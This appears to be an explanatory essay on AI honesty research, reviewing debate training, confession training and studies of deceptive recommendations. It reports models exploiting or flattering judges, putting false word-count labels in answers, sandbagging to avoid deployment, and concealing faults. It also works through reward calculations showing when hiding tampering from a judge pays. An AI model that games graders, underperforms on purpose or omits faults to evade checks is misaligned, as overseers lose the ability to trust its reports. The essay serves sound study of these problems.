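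Another result suggests that fooling the judge was simpler to learn than correct mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The model trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward between new and practised problems. The researchers conclude that learning to convince and exploit a judge generalises more easily than learning correct mathematics, perhaps because the judge has similar weaknesses on every question, so the same trick can work on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

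That supports the view that a policy of pleasing the judge can be short. But the comparison is with learning new mathematics, which takes much more than reporting what a model already knows. The simplicity argument assumes that the model already has a world model, and compares only the parts that use it. The result would be more direct evidence against honesty being the simplest policy if the model had already known the answers.

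When Alice debated Bob, she didn't develop the impersonation habit, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called problems flawed. In one debate, she claimed a minimum value for an expression without showing that any permitted numbers could reach it. Bob pointed this out in under a hundred words, and the judge ruled against her. An opponent who points out such gaps makes a solution that merely sounds right less likely to win.

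Alice's higher accuracy could come from either honest reporting or simulation. A simulator that expects competent criticism would also answer correctly if the criticism made every wrong answer lose. As in the overloaded cable example, the two policies give the same answer on any question where the judge can be convinced of the truth. The experiment shows that an opponent can increase the number of such questions, but it does not show which policy Alice would follow on the rest.

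Bob learned to be combative rather than to report honestly. He sometimes found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over ambiguous wording, such as whether numbers had to be real. He behaved this way whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to argue against Alice, because both prompts came with the same reward.

When Kenton and colleagues fixed Alice's model and rewarded Bob for correctly classifying her solutions, he learned to do it reasonably well, so his behaviour was not due to a lack of ability. When they instead rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, which they suggest may be because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Persuading this judge of the truth was evidently a different skill for Bob from knowing it, and in the main experiment he was rewarded only for persuading the judge that Alice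 was wrong.

Bob also exploited the judge in preliminary runs without a word limit. His critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalized him for going over. They think debaters trained without such restrictions will probably exploit the judge by default. The limits also prevent Bob from explaining subtle errors in detail, which are the errors the judge most needs help with.

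In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they can accept a Bob who lies if he makes Alice more accurate. On this view, the method can be safe even if Bob is dishonest. This argument is less reassuring when one network plays both roles, as it did in this experiment.

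Other variants suggest that the benefit comes from an opponent who improves alongside Alice. Alice exploited the judge faster when it chose the better of two of her solutions than when it judged one at a time. A critic that did not learn worked no better than no critic. With a weakened judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique kept the judge more accurate, and her solutions were nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But she used her rebuttal for bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. The extra turn seems to have improved her first answer, even though neither debater's later statements were what a judge should want.

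### Debaters with beliefs of their own

In their October 2025 study of debates on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues measured what the debaters believed before the debates began, which accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't show. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) about each of 300 scenarios five times, and then again in different words. One scenario was about whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 scenarios on which each model's answers were consistent, and treated those answers as the model's beliefs.

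When the models read a description of a judge likely to disagree with them, they tended to take the judge's side. For example, the researchers paired a model that put duty above retribution with a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. Without a description, the models nearly always kept to their beliefs. The difference was significant in every comparison (p < 0.0001).

A judge simulator would choose this way, but the models were also following instructions to persuade the judge. The result shows that a model can easily set its own view aside when told to win, so debate training wouldn't have to create that ability from scratch.

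Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, where they argued alone, than in debate. This is what one would expect if an opponent makes it riskier for a model to defend a view it doesn't hold. But the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

The models then debated one another, taking both sides of each scenario for up to three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged the debates. The researchers gave each debater an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which a larger gap means the higher-rated side is more likely to win. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, o3 rated highest at +110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lowest at −88.3, which implies o3 would beat Gemini about 76% of the time. All four models had an advantage when they argued for their own beliefs.

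Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Haiku's own beliefs are another plausible explanation. Haiku tended to choose the same side of a scenario no matter who defended it, reaching the same verdict in 84.5% of judgments on average when the debaters wrote simultaneously. If Haiku usually shared the debaters' beliefs, arguments for those beliefs would win more often without being any better. A judge with the opposite beliefs might reverse the result, but the experiment didn't include one. The vindictive judge existed only in the description given to the debaters, and Haiku was told to be objective.

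When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer the first and had the last word. An honest debater could gain from this as much as a dishonest one, so a win in such a debate is weaker evidence of which side was telling the truth.

When GPT-5-chat compared the arguments outside the debates, it generally preferred those against the debating model's own belief for their evidence, clarity and relevance (p < 0.0001 for each in the debates where the models took turns). Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. That would fit the idea that a liar needs extra machinery, although a more elaborate argument doesn't necessarily come from a policy with a longer description. The judge's criteria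 could also reverse the incentive to argue from belief. In these debates, Haiku chose the side it found right, and debaters won more often when they argued from belief. A judge who rewarded the clearer and better-supported argument would often have favoured the debater arguing against its own belief.

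## Tests of whether honesty is the easier output

A debater that admits a weakness in its answer helps its opponent win, so debate experiments can't easily separate how hard honesty is from how much it is rewarded. OpenAI removed that penalty in a test that trained a model to answer a question and then write a "confession", a separate report on how well the answer followed the instructions. The researchers expected honest reports because telling the truth is easier than inventing an elaborate lie. The simplicity argument relies on a similar claim.

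### A report that can't hurt the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the training, which used a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for the report. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model acts as the judge and scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting what it did.

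The judge has no label for whether the answer really complied, and it doesn't see the model's private reasoning. In the discussion under a later post, Barak, Wu and colleagues explain that showing the judge the reasoning didn't seem to help much, and that they want confessions to work even if models come to reason in ways people can't read.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including scheming, cheating and making things up. Averaged across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour it failed to admit would therefore be 8.8% if it misbehaved half of the time, or 22% if it misbehaved a fifth of the time. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

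### Why admitting might pay

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, call honesty "the path of least resistance" for a model writing a confession. They give the example of a hard programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating pays better on the task itself. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half of the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated. Honesty therefore earns more whenever

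P(judge accepts the admission) > P(judge accepts the denial)

They also argue that admissions are easy to write and easy to check. A model that cheated on purpose already has the evidence, and a judge can verify one named fault with less work than searching the whole answer would take.

Neither reason requires the honest policy to have a shorter description. The inequality compares how often each report wins, so it could hold even if honest reporting took more bits to specify. The point about evidence is closer to the simplicity argument, because a model that has to invent evidence for a denial needs something like F, the part of a deliberate liar that produces persuasive falsehoods. But a denial such as "I followed every instruction" needs no invented evidence and is shorter than most admissions.

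### Fooling the judge and then admitting it

To see whether confessions would stay honest under a judge that the model could fool, the researchers trained the model on writing tasks that fixed the number of words in each sentence. A weaker model, which was bad at counting, judged both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences instead of counting carefully. In its confession, it wrote that it had failed to meet the word counts despite adding the labels.

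According to Wu, the judge at first caught about half of the answers with wrong word counts, and fewer as the model learned the trick. Over the same period, the share of these answers that the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%.

This is a strong result for confessions, since the judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool. It is weaker evidence about which policy the model learned, because a judge simulator would also have put false labels in its answer and then admitted to them if the judge was more likely to believe the admission than a denial. Barak and colleagues think the judge could easily verify that a word count was wrong once the model pointed it out. That makes the experiment similar to the overloaded cable, where the honest reporter and the simulator both tell the truth.

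The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on the same writing tasks without the confession reward. Wu expects that its confessions would have been much less accurate, but they might have improved too, because a model that has learned a trick may be better at recognising it.

A second analysis compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had broken a particular instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. But the researchers also looked for confessions that intentionally left out misbehaviour and found none, even before training. There was little dishonesty to remove, so the improvement may come mainly from more thorough reports.

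Wu accepts that this is possible. The judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession contains more sentences that could count as an admission. On some tests, the model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it had not done. But almost all the tests differed from the training tasks, and the researchers scored them by asking about one specific kind of misbehaviour, so the model probably didn't just learn the training judge's preferences. Wu also argues that trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. The difference matters for the simplicity argument, though, because a simulator that has learned that its judge likes thorough reports will write them.

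Models may also be poor judges of their own work. In a discussion of separate experiments on AI monitors, Wu concluded from another team's graph that models judge themselves more leniently than they judge other models in the confession format. Wu also wondered whether the ratings in those experiments were very informative. A model that overrates its work may still be reporting what it believes, which is the sense of honesty that matters here.

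### When concealment pays better

One commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues accepts their hypothesis for current models but expects it to fail for more capable ones. He or she imagines a model that does something people would struggle to notice, such as tampering with a measurement. When asked for a confession, the model acts as a judge simulator and writes what a person would have written after looking at the obvious signs. It may do this without plotting anything, just because it learned from human text to write what people would write.

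The commenter argues that in such cases honesty is neither favoured by priors nor easy to encourage or verify. A report of no problems, or of only a trivial one, is as hard to check as the original answer. This is a good reply to the claim that confessions are easy to check, which is true only of confessions that name the fault.

The thread also contains a numerical example. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering if the model doesn't mention it. If the model does explain it, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking the report as inaccurate. With a reward of 1 for a report the judge accepts and 0 otherwise, the expected rewards are

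admit only to minor faults: 1 − 0.001 = 0.999

explain the tampering: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The model earns more by concealing the tampering. These probabilities are illustrative, but this holds whenever the judge is more likely to misunderstand an honest explanation than to notice that one is missing.

Developers can change the penalties so that honesty earns more reward than concealment. In this example, the penalty for concealment has to be more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood explanation, because misunderstanding is 50 times as likely as detection. The researchers replied that they do impose a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering or judgement calls, and that they are exploring ways to give the judge more computation than the model. If the extra computation raised the chance of detection to 1%, the penalty for concealment would only have to be just over five times the penalty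 for a misunderstood explanation.

The commenter suggests another remedy, a bonus for the most serious fault that the model accurately admits. The commenter thinks this would probably work for faults that the judge has more than a 20% chance of understanding. At 20%, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward, since 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1. A bonus that large would also encourage a model to exaggerate its faults if the judge might believe the exaggeration.

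In reply to the original criticism, Boaz Barak argues that concealment requires a model to predict what the judge will fail to detect. A model that predicts the judge perfectly may well learn to conceal, but if its predictions are imperfect, concealing is risky and admitting is safer, because the model can support an admission with evidence. The risk of concealing is greater if the judge may have more computing power than the model.

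Imperfect prediction isn't always enough to make honesty pay. A model unsure whether the chance of detection is 0.1% or 1% should still conceal the tampering, because both are below 5%. But suppose it sees a 10% chance that the judge is much better than it seems and would notice the tampering 60% of the time. The average chance of detection is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 6.1%

and admitting the tampering pays better. Barak's argument therefore depends on models having serious doubts about their judge, which they may lose after a long training run against the same one.

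Developers could create such doubts deliberately. Another commenter proposes that they plant known opportunities to cheat, so the judge can reward an honest report of cheating it would otherwise have missed. Planting about one in twenty of the tampering opportunities is enough to reverse the earlier result, provided the judge never errs on the planted cases and the model can't tell them apart from the rest.

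| Situation | Concealing fails | Admitting fails | Pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cheating (invented figures) | 30% | 1% | Admitting |
| Subtle tampering | 0.1% | 5% | Concealing |
| Subtle tampering, with doubts about the judge | 6.1% | 5% | Admitting |
| Subtle tampering, with 5% of opportunities planted | 5.1% | 4.8% | Admitting |

The test in the last row works only if the model cannot recognise the planted cases. A reply in the thread raises this problem, particularly for a scheming model, and compares it to how models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model that recognised all the planted cases could confess to those and conceal the rest.

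In such cases, the researchers hope that honesty in confessions becomes a reflex. They compare this to training a model to write an exclamation mark after every "apple", a habit that even a very capable model might be unable to stop. This relies on a preference for simple rules, since "always confess" is shorter than "confess unless the judge won't notice". They concede that a model aware of its reflex might try to get around it, for example by adding misleading material to its context before the confession.

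A harsher commenter says the confessions approach is mostly a rediscovery of where the Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge began. The two are similar, since a confession is a reporter's answer about the model's own conduct, and in both cases the reporter could end up simulating people. But the contest sought methods that work in the worst case, and confessions could fail that standard and still catch a good deal of misbehaviour by current models.

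### Thinking for longer before answering

OpenAI's experiments reward a model for its report, whereas Yuan and colleagues gave no reward and looked at which answers models tend towards by default in moral dilemmas. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and six openly available models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Honesty in these dilemmas usually cost between $1,000 and $100,000.

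The researchers compared a model's immediate choice with its choice after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Reasoning made models more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect, though the length made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. By contrast, people seem to be more honest under time pressure, according to experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite.

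In these experiments, models recommended deception less often when they had more time to think. If deception needed extra computation, more time should have made it easier. But the models only had to pick between two options the researchers had written, so the result can't show how much computation it takes to construct a persuasive lie. The experiments also tested what models recommend, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not act on its own advice.

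The researchers doubt that models were simply finding better arguments for honesty. They gave Gemini 3 Flash about a thousand words of another model's reasoning, cut off before the decision, and asked it to predict the recommendation. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest but only 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which the researchers describe as no better than chance.

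However, that comparison understates how informative the reasoning was. The sample contained equal numbers of honest and deceptive recommendations, and Gemini predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest ones. So when it did predict deception, it was right about 95% of the time (53 out of every 56 predictions). The reasoning often revealed deception, but in nearly half of the deceptive cases it looked as if it would lead to an honest recommendation.

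Yuan and colleagues propose instead that deceptive answers are less stable, so a model that keeps thinking tends to move away from them. They tested this by rewording the dilemmas, resampling the answers and adding noise. They also checked which option a model would choose after each sentence of its reasoning. When reasoning changed the model's initial choice, runs of consecutive honest choices were longer than runs of deceptive ones. Honest runs also tended to lengthen more consistently than deceptive runs as the reasoning continued.

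They also took pairs of internal states from separate lines of reasoning that led to the same choice, and moved gradually from one state to the other. Gemma 3 12B kept its choice along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. The smaller Qwen 3 4B kept its choice along every path of both kinds, and a modest difference appeared only when the researchers added noise. The dilemmas on which reasoning turned deception into honesty also varied by model. Of those where this happened for at least one of two models, an average of only about 17% showed it for both.

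### Why stability isn't description length

A deceptive answer that disappears on a second try might seem to be the more complicated one. But resampling measures how often a model gives each answer, which can be unrelated to how many bits each policy takes. Consider two rules:

- Choose the honest option nine times out of ten.
- Choose the deceptive option nine times out of ten.

The honest rule and the deceptive rule have descriptions of almost the same length. Under the honest rule, a deceptive answer changes on 90% of second tries and an honest one on 10%, while under the deceptive rule, an honest answer changes on 90% and a deceptive one on 10%. A tester could use these rates to correctly identify which rule a model follows, but not to show that this rule is the simpler one.

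The honest and deceptive answers in these experiments also come from the same network, following one policy that recommends honesty in some cases and deception in others. The simplicity argument instead compares different policies that training could produce. To test that argument using stability, researchers would have to train networks that follow each policy and compare how much they can alter each network's parameters before its behaviour changes. This would be closer to measuring simplicity as volume.

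If a model answers honestly by default and continues to do so after small disturbances, it may stay honest through debate training even if the judge's verdicts are noisy, though not necessarily if the judge makes consistent mistakes.

### Leaving something out

The simplicity argument is strongest against elaborate falsehoods. A model can also mislead by leaving something out, which is far simpler because it doesn't require inventing evidence or keeping a false story consistent. In the dilemma about a teammate's analysis, Yuan and colleagues count accepting the praise and saying nothing as the deceptive option.

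A partial report can even be easier to produce than a complete one, which has to identify every fault and explain it in terms the judge understands. The model can leave out the faults that are hardest to explain. In the crosswind example, it could truthfully admit to rounding a load incorrectly and never mention that the bridge will collapse.

The rule "leave out anything the judge would not notice" has eight words, or 48 bits if a language model gives each word a probability of 1/64. Adding this rule to an honest policy therefore reduces its prior odds by a factor of 2<sup>48</sup>, assuming the model can already predict what the judge will notice. That is a large handicap, but rewards could overcome it quickly. In the tampering example, concealment earns an extra 0.049 per report. If a full extra reward counts for one bit, the handicap disappears after about 980 such reports:

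48 / 0.049 ≈ 980

OpenAI rewards completeness to discourage omissions, but the judge can only penalise those it notices. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out problems nobody knew to ask about. They think the model's private reasoning may reveal such problems better, because a confession has a fixed structure.

One of their tests shows how a confession can be accurate but incomplete. The model learned that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50% on an evaluation, and it sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly. Confession training appeared to make the model worse at admitting this. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the threshold.

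A commenter found this worrying because developers rarely have such clear evidence of why a model misbehaved, and the training seemed to make it harder to get. Confession training might reveal cheating while making other kinds of misbehaviour less visible. Barak and colleagues agreed that the result needs more study and said confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. Finding out why usually requires an experiment, such as running the same test without mentioning the threshold. They also pointed out that the result depends partly on whether misbehaviour means giving wrong answers or giving them for that reason.

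The model may not know why it gave the wrong answers, so the omission isn't necessarily dishonest. The finding that no confession intentionally left out misbehaviour is uncertain for the same reason. Researchers can recognise an intentional omission only if they have some evidence of what the model knew, and they are likely to lack that evidence in the cases that matter most.

Some omissions are easy to prevent. The researchers give the example of a request on the edge of a safety policy, where it is unclear whether the model should comply. Whatever it decides, it should say clearly in its confession that the case was difficult. The judge can reward that without knowing the right decision, so the model can learn to mention difficult cases as a habit. This works for problems the judge would recognise as worth mentioning, but not for a fact that only the model has noticed.

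Another suggestion in the thread is to ask for a second confession about anything the first left out, then a third, and so on. The developers could train one model to confess honestly and another to deceive, while a third model tries to tell which confessions are honest. The commenter notes that this begins to resemble debate and expects many criticisms of debate to apply here too.
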